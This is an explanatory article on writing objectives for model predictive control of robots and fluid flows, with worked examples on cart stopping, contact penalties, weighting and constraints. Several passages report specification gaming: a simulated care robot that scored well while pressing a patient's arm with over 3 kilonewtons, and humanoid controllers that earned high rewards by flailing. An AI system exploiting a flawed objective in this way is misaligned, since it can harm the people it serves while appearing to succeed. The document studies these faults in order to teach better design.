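# Writing the objective for model predictive control of robots and fluid flows, and how a badly chosen one makes the controller unsafe

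## What a predictive controller does and where the objective enters

Model predictive control (MPC) steers a machine or a physical process by planning repeatedly. A computer predicts what the machine will do over the next few moments, searches for the sequence of actions that scores best, carries out only the first action, then measures again and makes a new plan. MPC has been used since the 1980s in chemical plants and oil refineries, whose processes change slowly enough to leave time to compute. Faster computers have since brought the method to walking robots, quadrotors and miniature racing cars, and researchers also use it to control the flow of air or water around solid bodies.

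The controller scores each plan with a formula, called the *objective* or *cost function*, and picks the plan with the lowest score. A person usually writes this formula. It is meant to represent the *intended task*, which is what the people responsible want to happen, whether or not anyone has written it down. An objective is *misspecified* when it ranks some behaviours differently from the intended task. A controller with a misspecified objective can do every calculation correctly and still behave in the wrong way.

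### The loop and the problem inside it

Each cycle starts with measurements, which the controller uses to determine the machine's *state*, the numbers that, together with future actions, are enough to predict its motion. For a cart on a rail, these are position and velocity. Robots rarely measure their whole state directly, so a filter estimates it from sources such as joint sensors and cameras. The computer then predicts the result of any sequence of actions using a *dynamics model*, a function that takes the current state and an action and returns the next state. An optimiser searches for the sequence with the lowest total cost. The controller applies the first action for one sampling interval, often a small fraction of a second, then measures again. It keeps the rest of the plan only as a starting guess for the next search.

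The controller discards most of each plan because the plan depends on an estimate of where the machine was and a forecast of its surroundings, and an unexpected load or a moving obstacle can make both wrong.

Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, a set of graduate lecture notes written with substantial drafting help from GPT, gives the problem that the controller solves at each cycle. Slightly simplified, it reads:

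$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \; J=\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\ell(x_i,u_i)+\Phi(x_N)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad x_0=\hat{x},\quad x_{i+1}=f(x_i,u_i),\quad x_i\in\mathcal{X},\quad u_i\in\mathcal{U}.$$

Here $x_i$ is the predicted state $i$ steps ahead and $u_i$ is the action at that step. The prediction starts from $\hat{x}$, the latest estimate of the real state, and $f$ is the dynamics model. $N$ is the *horizon*, the number of steps the prediction covers. The *stage cost* $\ell$ penalizes each predicted step, and the *terminal cost* $\Phi$ penalizes the last predicted state, as a stand-in for everything that happens after the prediction stops. The sets $\mathcal{X}$ and $\mathcal{U}$ contain the states and actions that the designer allows, such as positions clear of a wall or forces within a motor's range. These limits are *constraints*, which a plan must satisfy whatever its cost.

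People specify what they want through $\ell$, $\Phi$ and the limits they choose to impose. The estimate $\hat{x}$ describes the system's current state, and the model $f$ describes how that state changes.

### A cart, by hand

Take a cart that moves at 1 m/s towards a mark 1.5 m ahead, where it should stop. One step lasts one second, which is absurdly coarse for a real controller but keeps the arithmetic short. The action $a$ is an acceleration, and to make a search by hand possible, allow only three values: brake (−1 m/s²), coast (0) and accelerate (+1 m/s²). With position $p$ and velocity $v$, the model is school mechanics:

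$$p_{i+1}=p_i+v_i+\tfrac12 a_i,\qquad v_{i+1}=v_i+a_i.$$

Let the stage cost be $\ell=(p-1.5)^2+0.5\,a^2$, which increases with distance from the mark and with effort. The factor 0.5 is a *weight* that sets how much effort counts relative to distance. Let the terminal cost be $\Phi=(p-1.5)^2+v^2$, which increases with distance from the mark and speed at the end of the plan. A horizon of two steps gives nine possible plans.

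| Plan | Position after 1 s (m) | Position after 2 s (m) | Velocity after 2 s (m/s) | Cost $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| coast, brake | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0 | 3.00 |
| coast, coast | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1 | 3.75 |
| brake, coast | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 4.75 |
| brake, accelerate | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1 | 5.50 |
| accelerate, brake | 1.5 | 3.0 | 1 | 6.50 |
| brake, brake | 0.5 | 0.0 | −1 | 7.50 |
| coast, accelerate | 1.0 | 2.5 | 2 | 8.00 |
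| accelerate, coast | 1.5 | 3.5 | 2 | 10.75 |
| accelerate, accelerate | 1.5 | 4.0 | 3 | 18.50 |

The winning plan's objective value is the sum of $1.5^2=2.25$ for starting 1.5 m short, $0.5^2=0.25$ for being 0.5 m short one second later, 0.5 for braking, and 0 at the end. The controller applies "coast" and drops the rest. A second later it measures a position of 1.0 m and a velocity of 1 m/s, and scores nine new plans from there. "Brake, coast" now has the lowest objective value, 0.75, compared with 2.00 for "coast, brake". The cart brakes and comes to rest on the mark. The second plan agrees with the remainder of the first only because the model was exact and nothing disturbed the cart.

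### Two kinds of solver

A real robot has many joints, a continuous range for each action and perhaps dozens of steps to plan, so no solver can try every plan. One family of solvers uses gradients, computing how much $J$ would change if each action changed slightly and repeatedly adjusting the whole sequence to lower $J$. This takes little computation. *Underactuated Robotics* (Tedrake, 2024), the notes for an MIT course, points out that one simulation forward in time and one pass backward yield all the derivatives, by the same algorithm that trains neural networks. If the model is linear, the cost quadratic with suitable weights and the limits linear, the problem has no local minimum worse than the best one, and the solver reliably finds the lowest cost. The cart problem meets these conditions once the cart's acceleration may take any value between −1 and 1. When a vehicle can pass an obstacle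 on the left or on the right, the problem has several local minima, and the solver tends to settle in whichever one is near its starting guess.

The other family works by sampling. Its best-known member in robotics is model predictive path integral control (MPPI). It starts from a current plan $u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}$ and makes $K$ noisy copies of it by adding a random perturbation $\varepsilon_i^{(j)}$ to action $i$ of copy $j$. The perturbations follow a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance $C$, a matrix that sets how widely the noise spreads. The computer simulates every copy and adds up the cost $S_j$ of the states it passes through. Then it gives each copy a weight and shifts the plan by the weighted average of the perturbations:

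$$\omega_j=\frac{\exp(-\tilde S_j/\lambda)}{\sum_{m=1}^{K}\exp(-\tilde S_m/\lambda)},\qquad u_i^{\text{new}}=u_i+\sum_{j=1}^{K}\omega_j\,\varepsilon_i^{(j)}.$$

The corrected score $\tilde S_j=S_j+\lambda\sum_i u_i^{\mathsf T}C^{-1}\varepsilon_i^{(j)}$ accounts for the samples clustering around the current plan while the method measures effort from zero. The *temperature* $\lambda$ sets how strongly the weighting favors copies with lower corrected scores. If two copies have corrected scores of 3.00 and 3.75, the worse one gets 47% of the weight of the better one at $\lambda=1$ and about 1/1,800 of it at $\lambda=0.1$.

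In MPPI, some solver settings are also part of the objective. The cost $S_j$ penalizes only states, and the penalty on effort comes from the noise. Lee derives an implied quadratic penalty on the actions with weight $R=\lambda C^{-1}$. Halving the standard deviation of the noise therefore quadruples the penalty on effort, even if the engineer only wanted a finer search.

Sampling needs no derivatives, so it works with contacts, lookup tables and neural networks. Tedrake thinks it is popular with neural models mainly because a graphics processor can simulate 10,000 samples in about the time it takes to simulate one. But if only one draw in a thousand would give a good plan, a batch of a thousand independent draws contains no good plan 37% of the time. Averaging good plans can also produce a bad one. In Lee's example, some paths pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, and their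 average hits it, so the averaged plan needs its own check before the controller executes it.

### Which parts a person supplies

Engineers can fit the dynamics model to data instead of deriving it from physics. Lee lists a food-cutting robot as a case where the mechanics are hard to analyze and a learned model makes the predictions. Measurements can show whether such a model is accurate, and if it isn't, a planner can exploit its errors.

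The terminal cost can also be learned from data. It represents the cost still to come after the horizon. The stage cost, the limits and the true dynamics together determine the lowest achievable value of that cost, so a learned estimate of it can be checked, at least in principle.

Measurements of the cart can't determine the stage cost, because they can't settle whether arriving a second earlier is worth braking harder. A person usually writes the cost and its weights, along with the constraints, though the cost can also be fitted to human demonstrations or to people's judgements of which behaviour is better.

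Much of the research on badly written objectives uses rewards instead of costs. It comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from experience to collect as much reward as possible, and the designer writes the reward function. If the reward is $-\ell$, the plan with the lowest total cost is also the plan with the highest total reward. A reward function that ranks a bad behaviour above a good one therefore has a matching cost function that does the same over the same stretch of time. Findings about how a learning system discovers the bad behaviour during training are less certain to apply, because a predictive controller runs a new search at every cycle and looks only $N$ steps ahead.

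### Three faults that look alike

Suppose the cart coasts past its target and stops a metre beyond it, at 2.5 m, three seconds after the start. A wrong objective, a wrong model or a failed search could each produce this motion.

Raising the weight on effort from 0.5 to 4 gives a wrong objective that makes the cart overshoot the mark. At the second cycle, with the cart half a metre short of the mark, the best plan that starts by braking has an objective value of 4.25 and coasting has 3.75. The controller picks the lower value, so the cart coasts. Braking doesn't have the lower value until the cart is at 2 m, already past the mark.

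A wrong model can make the cart stop in the same place. If the weight is set back to 0.5 but the brake acts one second later than the model assumes, the controller commands braking at the right moment, but the cart rolls on for another second before it starts to slow.

The search can fail even when the weight and the brake are as they should be. Suppose a sampling solver happens to draw no plan that begins with braking at the second cycle. The best plan in its batch has an objective value of 2.00. A plan with a lower value, 0.75, exists, but the solver never scored it.

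An engineer can tell which of these has happened from the controller's logs, but not by watching the cart. Lee recommends comparing each predicted next state with the estimate that follows it. For the late brake, this comparison reveals the fault, because the model predicted a cart at rest at 1.5 m and the sensors measured it at 2.0 m, still moving. If predictions and measurements agree, the engineer can write the obvious plan by hand, "brake now", and score it with the controller's own model and objective. If this plan has a lower cost than the solver's plan, the search failed. If it has a higher cost even though everybody involved would prefer it, the objective is probably at fault. On a real robot, the test is less conclusive because the faults often occur together and there may be no obvious plan to score.

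After the third second, the cart with the failed search reverses and parks on the mark once its solver draws a proper batch. The cart with the late brake rolls back through the mark, and five seconds after the start it is at 0.5 m, still moving backwards at 2 m/s. The cart with the wrong objective stays at 2.5 m permanently, because standing still gives an objective value of 3.00 over the horizon, while the best plan that starts by moving back gives 6.50. This cart measures its one-metre error correctly at every cycle, but feedback corrects the estimate of the state, and nothing in the standard loop corrects $\ell$.

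Engineers sometimes mistake a solver failure for a badly chosen cost. Tedrake notes that when a solver returns an awful plan or reports that no plan exists, the user cannot tell whether the problem is impossible or the solver is stuck in a local minimum. A common response is to add terms to the cost and adjust the weights until the motion looks right. Tedrake calls this a "slippery slope" and prefers to give the solver a better starting guess. His approach is sensible because a cost changed to work around a weak solver no longer represents the task, and it may rank plans badly once a better solver is available.

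### Wiener's warning and Russell's criticism

*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), a *Science* article adapted from a lecture given the previous December, raised an early concern about machines that pursue a badly stated purpose. Norbert Wiener was a mathematician at MIT whose book *Cybernetics* had dealt with control and communication in living things and machines. In one of his examples, a bottle factory is programmed for maximum productivity, and the owner may go bankrupt with a huge stock of unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. In the notation above, the stage cost credits every bottle made and has no term for unsold bottles.

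Wiener's argument assumes that the purpose given to the machine is incomplete and that the machine acts too fast or too irrevocably for anyone to step in. People who repeat the argument tend to omit the second premise. Wiener observes that by the time a driver has reacted and stopped the car, it may already have hit a wall. Under those conditions, the purpose put into the machine had better be "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

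He was writing mostly about machines that learn to play games, but his second premise clearly holds for a robot controller that replans many times a second, because no operator can read a plan before the next one replaces it. The premise holds much less well for a predictive controller on a slow chemical process, where operators may have time to notice a problem if they are measuring the quantity that has gone wrong.

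In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022), a computer scientist at Berkeley, extends the complaint to all machines built by fixing an objective and leaving the machine to optimise it. He calls this approach the "standard model" and says control theorists use it when they write cost functions, as do statisticians and economists. He objects that people have very little chance of stating their objectives completely and correctly outside the laboratory or an artificial setting such as a Go board. A more capable optimiser makes the problem worse because it is better at achieving the misstated objective.

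How far this applies to everyday control engineering is disputed. Russell is concerned with general-purpose AI, and he grants that the standard model has been increasingly successful so far. Tedrake believes that most trajectory problems do have a correct objective and set of constraints, and that the job is to find the best solution to them. Their views conflict less than they seem to, because Tedrake has in mind tasks like swinging up a pendulum, where a few numbers describe everything that matters, while Russell is thinking of machines operating among people, where nobody can write the full list. A robot that has to cross an occupied room falls somewhere between. Russell's remedy is to make the machine uncertain about the true objective, which he expects to make it more deferential to people. A predictive controller would then have to estimate the stage cost from evidence, as well as the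 state.

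## Writing the cost for a robot that must cross a room without hitting anything

The owners of a robot that has to cross an occupied room can state its task in one sentence: get to the far door reasonably quickly, without hitting anything or alarming anyone. The controller needs a number for every plan it considers. Engineers usually produce that number by writing a separate cost for each concern and adding the costs up. A robotics textbook from the University of Illinois writes the result as a weighted sum,

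$$J=\sum_i w_i J_i ,$$

where each $J_i$ measures one concern and the weight $w_i$ scales its contribution. Each term stands for some part of the task, and each also makes some behaviour cheap that nobody asked for.

### The terms and their side effects

The first term is usually the squared distance to the goal, added at every predicted step. Without it, the plan with the lowest cost is often to stay where the robot is. Squaring makes large distances count heavily and small ones hardly at all. A robot 6 m from the goal adds 36 per step, and a robot 10 cm away adds 0.01. The robot therefore hurries at the start and may stop slightly short, because covering the last few centimetres reduces the distance term by less than the effort adds to the cost. Straight-line distance also ignores furniture. To get round a sofa in its path, the robot may first have to move away from the goal, which raises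 the term. If the prediction ends before the detour brings the robot closer, waiting in front of the sofa has a lower cost than going round it.

A cost of 1 for each second before arrival stands for "reasonably quickly", but on its own it produces extreme driving. The Illinois textbook shows that in many systems the fastest control jumps between its limits. Its example is a racing driver, who loses time whenever he brakes or accelerates at less than full force. A robot that can speed up and slow down at 1 m/s² would cross 5 m in about 4.5 s and pass the middle of the room at 2.2 m/s, faster than most people walk. A pure time cost also fails when the controller looks only a few seconds ahead and no plan reaches the door in that time, because all plans then cost the same.

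Control effort, usually the squared action, stands for energy, wear and harshness. It is lowest when the robot does nothing, which is why the cart with too high an effort weight stayed a metre past its mark. The designer also has to decide what counts as zero effort. For a robot arm that works among obstacles, *ToMPC* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) penalizes only the difference between the motor torque and the torque that holds the arm up against gravity. If it penalized the torque itself, the controller could lower the cost by letting the arm sag.

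A smoothness term penalizes changes between one action and the next, so that the robot doesn't jerk or spill what it carries. It also penalizes emergency stops. If the term squares each change, going from coasting to braking at 2 m/s² in one step adds a penalty of $2^2=4$, while braking at 1 m/s² for one step first adds only $1^2+1^2=2$. The plan with the lower penalty reaches full braking one step later, which is fine unless someone, such as a child, suddenly runs in front of the robot.

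None of these terms mentions obstacles. The Illinois textbook works through a case in which a point has to reach a goal $g$ on the far side of a circular obstacle, with the running cost

$$L=\lVert p-g\rVert^2+0.01\,\lVert u\rVert^2+\frac{1}{10\,\Delta t}\,\rho(d).$$

Here $p$ is the position, $u$ the action, $\Delta t$ the length of a time step, $d$ the distance to the obstacle's edge, and $\rho$ a function that grows as $d$ shrinks. The last term makes the best path go around the obstacle instead of straight through it.

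A nearness term like this adds up step by step, so the robot lowers its total cost by passing obstacles quickly. Suppose that being within half a metre of a table costs 2 per second, and that the close stretch is 3 m long. The robot accumulates a cost of 6 at 1 m/s but only 3 at 2 m/s, although most people would want it to slow down there. The total also depends on the time step $\Delta t$. The computer multiplies $L$ by $\Delta t$ at each step, but the obstacle term contributes $\rho/10$ per step, however short the step is. Halving the step to get a finer prediction therefore doubles the obstacle term and leaves the other terms about the same, which changes the objective even though the weights are the same.

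Contact needs its own term, because a robot can be near many things without touching them. The simplest version adds a fixed penalty for each contact, so brushing a curtain counts as much as running into someone's knee. If it counts only the first touch, pushing harder afterwards adds no penalty. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), in which researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh compare automatic methods for writing rewards, describes a simulated care robot that learned to scratch a patient's itch. The robot scored well on the benchmark's own reward, yet at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with over 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kg and enough to cause severe pain. Other tasks require contact, such as wiping a table, and Jia and colleagues let the designer choose, direction by direction, whether the arm tracks a position or a force.

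### What a contact should cost

The contact penalty must be larger than the cost of the extra time needed to avoid the contact. In an invented example, the straight route across the room takes 10 s and touches an obstacle, while a detour takes 14 s and is clear. If each second adds 1 to the cost and a contact adds $C$, the total is $10+C$ for the straight route and 14 for the detour, so the controller takes the detour only if $C$ exceeds 4.

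Now suppose the obstacle is a person who is in the way one time in ten, and the controller minimizes the average cost. The straight route has an average cost of $10+0.1\,C$, so $C$ must exceed 40 for the controller to avoid that route. Or suppose a collision is certain but happens after 5 s and ends the run, as it might if the robot switches itself off or a simulator stops at the first collision. The running cost stops too, so the cost of the straight route is $5+C$, and $C$ must exceed 9.

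| What happens on the straight route | Average cost | The detour wins if |
|---|---|---|
| Contact every time, run continues | $10+C$ | $C>4$ |
| Contact every time at 5 s, run ends | $5+C$ | $C>9$ |
| Contact one time in ten, run continues | $10+0.1\,C$ | $C>40$ |
| Contact one time in ten at 5 s, run ends | $9.5+0.1\,C$ | $C>45$ |

A designer who sets $C$ to 20 after watching the robot clip the same table leg on every run has left a fivefold margin. But when the obstacle is the person who is in the way only one time in ten, the straight route costs 12 on average, so the robot still takes it.

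The threshold rises from 4 to 9 when a contact ends the run because an early crash avoids five seconds of running cost. Once someone notices this, it is easy to fix. If the designer adds the running cost for those five seconds to the crashed run, the threshold drops back to 4. But few people would think of the rule for ending a run as part of the objective, and researchers often leave it out of their papers. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examined ten publications on learned driving in detail. Only one thoroughly described its reward function, discount factor (which makes later rewards count less), termination conditions and time step. The team had to ask the researchers behind the other nine for the missing details.

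Setting $C$ to 10,000 to be safe can stop the robot from crossing at all. A one-in-a-thousand chance of contact then adds 10 to a plan's cost, as much as ten extra seconds. If every route across the room carries that much risk, the quickest crossing has a cost of 20, while standing in the doorway for the full 14-second prediction has a cost of 14, so the robot stays there. Any value of $C$ implies some level of acceptable risk, even if the designer hasn't worked it out.

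### Weights, units and Bryson's rule

The example was easy to work because everything was measured in seconds. A real cost adds square metres to squared accelerations, and the weights have to make them comparable. A common starting point is Bryson's rule, which bears the name of the control theorist Arthur Bryson. The designer decides the largest acceptable value of each quantity and sets its weight to one over the square of that value:

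$$w_i=\frac{1}{(\text{largest acceptable value of quantity } i)^2}.$$

Every squared term then equals 1 when its quantity reaches the limit. For the room-crossing robot, the numbers might be these (also invented):

| Quantity | Largest acceptable value | Cost at that value if all weights are 1 | Weight by Bryson's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the planned path | 0.1 m | 0.01 | 100 |
| Error in speed | 0.5 m/s | 0.25 | 4 |
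| Acceleration | 2 m/s² | 4 | 0.25 |

With all weights at 1, an acceleration at its limit costs 400 times as much as a path error at its limit, so the robot would hardly correct its path. If the engineer measured the path error in centimetres instead, the same 10 cm error would cost 100, 25 times as much as the acceleration, and the robot would jerk back to the path at every small deviation. Bryson's rule removes this dependence on units. In centimetres, the path error's weight becomes $1/10^2=0.01$, and a 10 cm error costs 1 as before.

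The rule still requires the designer to make the hard judgement of what is acceptable. An acceleration of 2 m/s² may be fine for an empty robot and too much for one carrying coffee. The rule also doesn't enforce its limits. A path error of 20 cm adds 4 to the cost, and the controller will allow that error if it reduces the rest of the cost by more than 4. The rule fails for collisions if the largest acceptable number is zero, because the weight is then one divided by zero. This suggests that collisions may belong among the hard constraints.

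Only the ratios between weights affect which plan the controller chooses. If the weight on each second rises from 1 to 10 and the weight on each contact from 5 to 50, the cost of the straight route rises from 15 to 150 and the cost of the detour from 14 to 140. The detour still has the lower cost, so a designer can fix one weight at 1 and tune the rest.

This takes more care in MPPI, where the weight on effort is implicit in the solver's settings. Multiplying every state cost by ten has the same effect as dividing the temperature $\lambda$ by ten. With either change, the solver weights the best samples much more heavily, and effort counts a tenth as much relative to the state costs.

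### The same cost in a different place

Suppose the designer of the room-crossing robot settles on $C=5$, and the robot takes its 14-second detour. Someone then moves the furniture, and the detour takes 18 s. The straight route still costs 15, so the robot now drives into the obstacle. The designer had chosen a weight just large enough to prevent a collision in the original room, rather than one that reflected how bad a collision is.

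*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes this as the normal situation. A designer checks that the reward gives the right behaviour in the scenarios they have in mind, but cannot check the ones that come later, such as a new type of terrain. The paper proposes treating the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) combines rewards written for one environment at a time, so the designer doesn't have to find a single set of weights that works everywhere. In its experiment, people wrote rewards for navigating small grid worlds, either for one world at a time or for all of them at once.

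Reusing a cost in a new environment can make one of its terms harmful. Surma and Jamshidnejad (2025), in *Fuzzy-Logic-based model predictive control*, simulated teams of two to ten robots searching for people in an unknown area of 40 by 40 cells. Their baseline was a cost that another team had written for drones searching a space without obstacles. Its four terms covered search effectiveness, uncertainty, response to detections and motion. The detection term drew a robot towards places where its sensors had reported a target.

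Surma and Jamshidnejad removed the detection term because false detections of people were more likely in their setting, and robots might have moved towards people who weren't there. In their sensor model, a robot identifies its own cell correctly 96% of the time, but accuracy falls with distance. By the paper's formula, the sensor reports a person in an empty cell five cells away roughly one time in five. They replaced the term with a reward for reaching cells where the probability of a person is close to 100%. They also dropped the motion cost, since manoeuvres carried no penalty in their simulation, and added a penalty for entering cells that probably contain an obstacle. They had therefore removed half of the original terms before the first run. The paper includes no results with the detection term left in, so the danger is the designers' judgement, but it is plausible given the sensor.

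Surma and Jamshidnejad's own new controller scores a route by adding up the value of the cells that the robot would observe and dividing by the largest number of cells that any route could observe. Dividing by the number actually observed would have let the optimiser raise the score by observing less. In a simplified example, one route observes 10 cells worth 0.9 each, and a second observes the same 10 cells and 30 more worth 0.3 each. Dividing by the number observed gives the first route 0.9 and the second 0.45, although the second finds out everything that the first does and more. With 40 as the divisor for both, the first route scores 0.225 and the second 0.45, so the controller prefers the second.

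In a larger version, a second planner divided the area into regions and marked a region as explored once its score fell below a threshold. In some runs the robots failed to finish the search in time because the planner had marked a few regions too early. Empty cells that were easy to see had lowered those regions' scores, while cells that were hard to see still needed a visit.

### An off-road vehicle that left its line

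*Structured Perception Representations for Off-road Dynamics Learning* (Nye, Triest and colleagues, October 2026) gives an example of a weighting problem on real hardware, at speeds above 10 m/s. The group, mostly at Carnegie Mellon University, tested a full-sized Yamaha all-terrain vehicle that drove itself with MPPI. They wanted to improve the dynamics model, not the cost. Their neural network predicts the vehicle's motion 5 s ahead in steps of 0.1 s, and at each step it looks up the terrain under the predicted tire tracks. On recorded drives, the best version reduced the squared position error by 17% compared with the strongest alternative. Ten times a second, the planner used the model to score 825 candidate plans, made up of 384 random variations and 441 fixed combinations of throttle and steering.

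The cost had four terms:

$$J=J_{\text{speed}}+J_{\text{lateral}}+K_{\text{track}}\,J_{\text{track}}+K_{\text{progress}}\,J_{\text{progress}}.$$

The first two are zero while speed and sideways acceleration stay within their limits, and infinite beyond them. $J_{\text{track}}$ is the average distance between the predicted positions and a reference line, and $J_{\text{progress}}$ is the length of the line that the plan covers. As printed, the formula adds progress as a cost, which would reward standing still, but according to the text the controller encourages progress. The team set the tracking weight $K_{\text{track}}$ significantly higher than $K_{\text{progress}}$ to discourage corner cutting.

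The failure happened on a 739 m course over flat gravel and dirt, with a target speed of 10 m/s. The vehicle averaged 8.02 m/s and reached 10.41 m/s. The published sequence starts with the vehicle at speed and close to its line. In the next frame, 400 milliseconds later, it is still close, but the planner's best plan now cuts inside the line. Later plans do the same, and the vehicle follows them closely. After two seconds of this, a human intervened because the vehicle was getting too close to dense vegetation.

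None of the four terms accounts for vegetation. Whoever chose the reference line had presumably kept it clear of the bushes, and the tracking weight decided how closely the vehicle followed it. The progress term rewards cutting corners, because a vehicle on the inside of a bend drives a shorter distance for the same length of line. In a hypothetical bend with a radius of 20 m, a vehicle that covers 40 m during the prediction while driving 2 m inside the line gets credit for $40\times 20/18=44.4$ m of progress. The extra 4.4 m outweighs the 2 m of tracking error whenever $K_{\text{track}}$ is less than 2.2 times $K_{\text{progress}}$. In a gentler bend with a radius of 40 m, the break-even ratio is about 1.05. A designer who tunes the ratio to 1.5 on gentle bends will see the vehicle stay on its line there and leave it in the sharper one. Higher speed also raises the break-even ratio. At 10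 m/s the vehicle covers 50 m in the same five seconds, and the ratio for the sharp bend rises to 2.8.

Nye and colleagues think the most likely cause was a tracking weight that was too low. They also blame sparse sampling, because none of the candidate action sequences led to a path close enough to the line. A low weight is a fault in the objective, while sparse sampling is a fault in the search. Scoring a hand-written plan that stays on the line, as with the cart, could distinguish the two. The published analysis doesn't include that score, and the team made only one run on this course, so nobody has shown that a higher weight would have prevented the failure. The tracking weight was already well above the progress weight, so sparse sampling may have mattered at least as much. Plans that broke the speed or acceleration limit had infinite cost, so whenever some did, the controller had fewer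 than 825 to choose from.

The group's main claim, that the learned model did not cause the incident, is probably right but should be qualified. The vehicle's computer couldn't run the most accurate version of the model, which relies on a denser terrain map. On data from these drives, the version used for steering had a mean squared error of 1.57 m², compared with 1.05 m² for the denser version and 1.35 m² for a simpler map-based model. The better evidence for the claim is the sequence of frames, which shows the vehicle going where the plan sent it. However, the vehicle drove the same course without an intervention using three other learned models, though only once with each, so that could easily be luck.

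### Weights that change near obstacles

If no fixed set of weights suits every situation, the designer can let the weights depend on the situation. The arm controller by Jia and colleagues does this near obstacles. It surrounds each obstacle with two distances. The arm may never come closer than the inner one, $d_1$, which is a hard constraint. Between the inner distance and the outer one, $d_2$, the controller multiplies the weights on reaching the goal and on applying the right force by

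$$\xi(d)=\exp\!\left(-\alpha\,\frac{d_2-d}{d_2-d_1}\right),$$

where $d$ is the current distance and $\alpha$ a positive number that the designer picks. With $\alpha=3$, an inner distance of 5 cm and an outer distance of 20 cm (my numbers would differ for a real arm, so treat these as an illustration), the goal keeps its full weight at 20 cm, 22% of it at 12.5 cm, and 5% at the inner limit.

The controller is also designed to move the arm aside before the conflict arises. The arm has more joints than it needs to place its hand, so the elbow can swing aside while the hand stays still. When an obstacle is within the outer distance, a further cost term rewards moving the nearest part of the arm away from it, but only through movements that don't disturb the hand.

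Shrinking the goal weights matches what most people would want when an obstacle lies on the way to the goal. It suits the task less well when the goal is beside an obstacle, such as a cup close to a wall. The weights on joint speed and motor effort stay the same, so relative to the goal weights they are twenty times as large at the inner limit as in open space, and the hand might stop short of the cup. The formula also adds three numbers to tune, $\alpha$ and the two distances.

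### Tuning by trial and error

Designers mostly choose the weights in a cost by trial and error. Knox and colleagues found explanations of how the reward was chosen in eight of the driving publications they studied. In all eight cases, the researchers had written a weighted sum and then adjusted the weights or terms by hand until the learning algorithm produced satisfactory driving. Knox and colleagues knew of no research on how this practice affects the result.

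The true measure of a task is often just 1 for success and 0 for failure, which gives a learning algorithm very little information, so designers replace it with a more informative reward. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) confirmed through computational experiments that a reward can be overfitted to a learning algorithm and its settings, so that it works well with the algorithm on which the designer tuned it and worse with another. They then watched experts design rewards under controlled conditions that imitated their usual work, and found overfitting there too.

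Their experiments concern reinforcement learning, but the same problem can arise in a predictive controller. An engineer who tunes a cost with 800 samples per cycle judges it only by the plans that 800 samples can find. A faster computer that searches more thoroughly may find a lower-cost plan that the engineer never saw and wouldn't have accepted.

The study also found a problem that carries over more directly. The experts tended to judge each situation and action separately, but a learning algorithm maximizes the sum of the rewards, and numbers that look sensible one at a time can add up to the wrong task. Suppose a designer gives the room-crossing robot a reward of 10 for going through the far door, which ends the run, and 1 for each second spent within a metre of it, since being close is good. Going through at once earns 10. With a five-second prediction, waiting four seconds and then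 going through earns 14. A predictive controller picks the second plan, carries out its first action, which is to wait, and plans again. The best plan is again to wait four seconds, so the robot never goes through the door.

Later work has tried to give designers better feedback, or to replace them. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduces a measure of how well a reward agrees with a person's preferences between sets of behaviours. A designer can use it to compare candidate rewards, but the paper acknowledges that it misleads if the stated preferences don't reflect what the person believes.

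Other researchers have a language model do the trial and error. The model writes several rewards as code, an algorithm trains a robot on each in simulation, and the model revises the most successful one. In one such run, eight rewards for teaching a robot arm to press a button all passed an initial check, but the success rates after training ranged from zero to 89%. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares six of these methods and tests 30 individual design choices, of which only four clearly helped. Extra rounds of revision brought diminishing returns. The authors suspect this is because most of the rewards are weighted sums and later rounds mainly adjust the coefficients, much as the human designers did.

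High scores didn't guarantee sensible behaviour either. Two of the authors watched videos of the trained robots and judged whether each had completed its task and whether it had done so naturally. Their judgements of completion had a correlation of 0.78 with the benchmark's scores on tabletop tasks for a robot arm, but only 0.26 on tasks for a humanoid robot. Nine of 67 trained humanoid controllers earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and the raters found all nine unnatural. There were only two raters, both of them authors, but the humanoids were flailing, so most other viewers would probably agree.

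To rule out the training algorithm as the cause of the strange movements, the authors wrote two controllers by hand, without any learning. One hopped while facing backwards and the other rocked in place, yet both scored about as well as the trained controllers on tasks meant to test walking and crawling. The fault was therefore in the benchmark's reward, and a predictive controller that used it as an objective would have the same odd movements among its best-scoring plans.

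## Deciding what is a cost and what is a constraint

In the room-crossing example, with any finite penalty on collisions, the controller could still choose a collision to avoid a long enough detour. If the designer instead sets a constraint that the robot must stay at least half a metre from people, the controller discards every plan that comes closer, however much time it would save.

The drawback of a constraint is that it can leave the controller with no allowed plan. Suppose someone steps backwards and ends up 40 cm from the robot, closer than the limit allows. Every plan starts from the current state, which already breaks the limit, so every plan is forbidden, including those that back away. A gradient solver reports that the problem is infeasible. A sampling solver such as MPPI, if it gives forbidden plans an infinite cost, assigns every sample a weight of zero and then has to divide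 zero by zero. The motors still need a command, so the engineer has to choose a fallback in advance, such as braking or continuing with the previous plan.

### Slack variables and exact penalties

A *hard constraint* is a limit that the plan must always satisfy, while a *soft constraint* allows violations but penalizes them. To soften a constraint, the designer adds a *slack variable* $s\ge 0$, which measures how far the plan goes past the limit, and includes a penalty on $s$ in the objective. The controller then always has a plan to choose, but its behavior depends heavily on the form of the penalty.

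Take a controller that wants $x=1$, with the cost $(x-1)^2$, under the limit $x\le 0$. As a hard constraint, the limit gives $x=0$. The soft version is

$$\min_{x,\,s}\;(x-1)^2+\text{penalty}(s)\quad\text{subject to}\quad x\le s,\; s\ge 0.$$

With the penalty $w s^2$, the controller minimizes $(x-1)^2+w x^2$ for positive $x$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $x=1/(1+w)$, which is positive for every finite $w$, so the controller always breaks the limit slightly. A squared penalty is almost flat near zero, so very small violations add little to the objective. At $w=100$, moving from $x=0$ to $x=0.01$ reduces the first term by about 0.02 and increases the penalty by 0.01.

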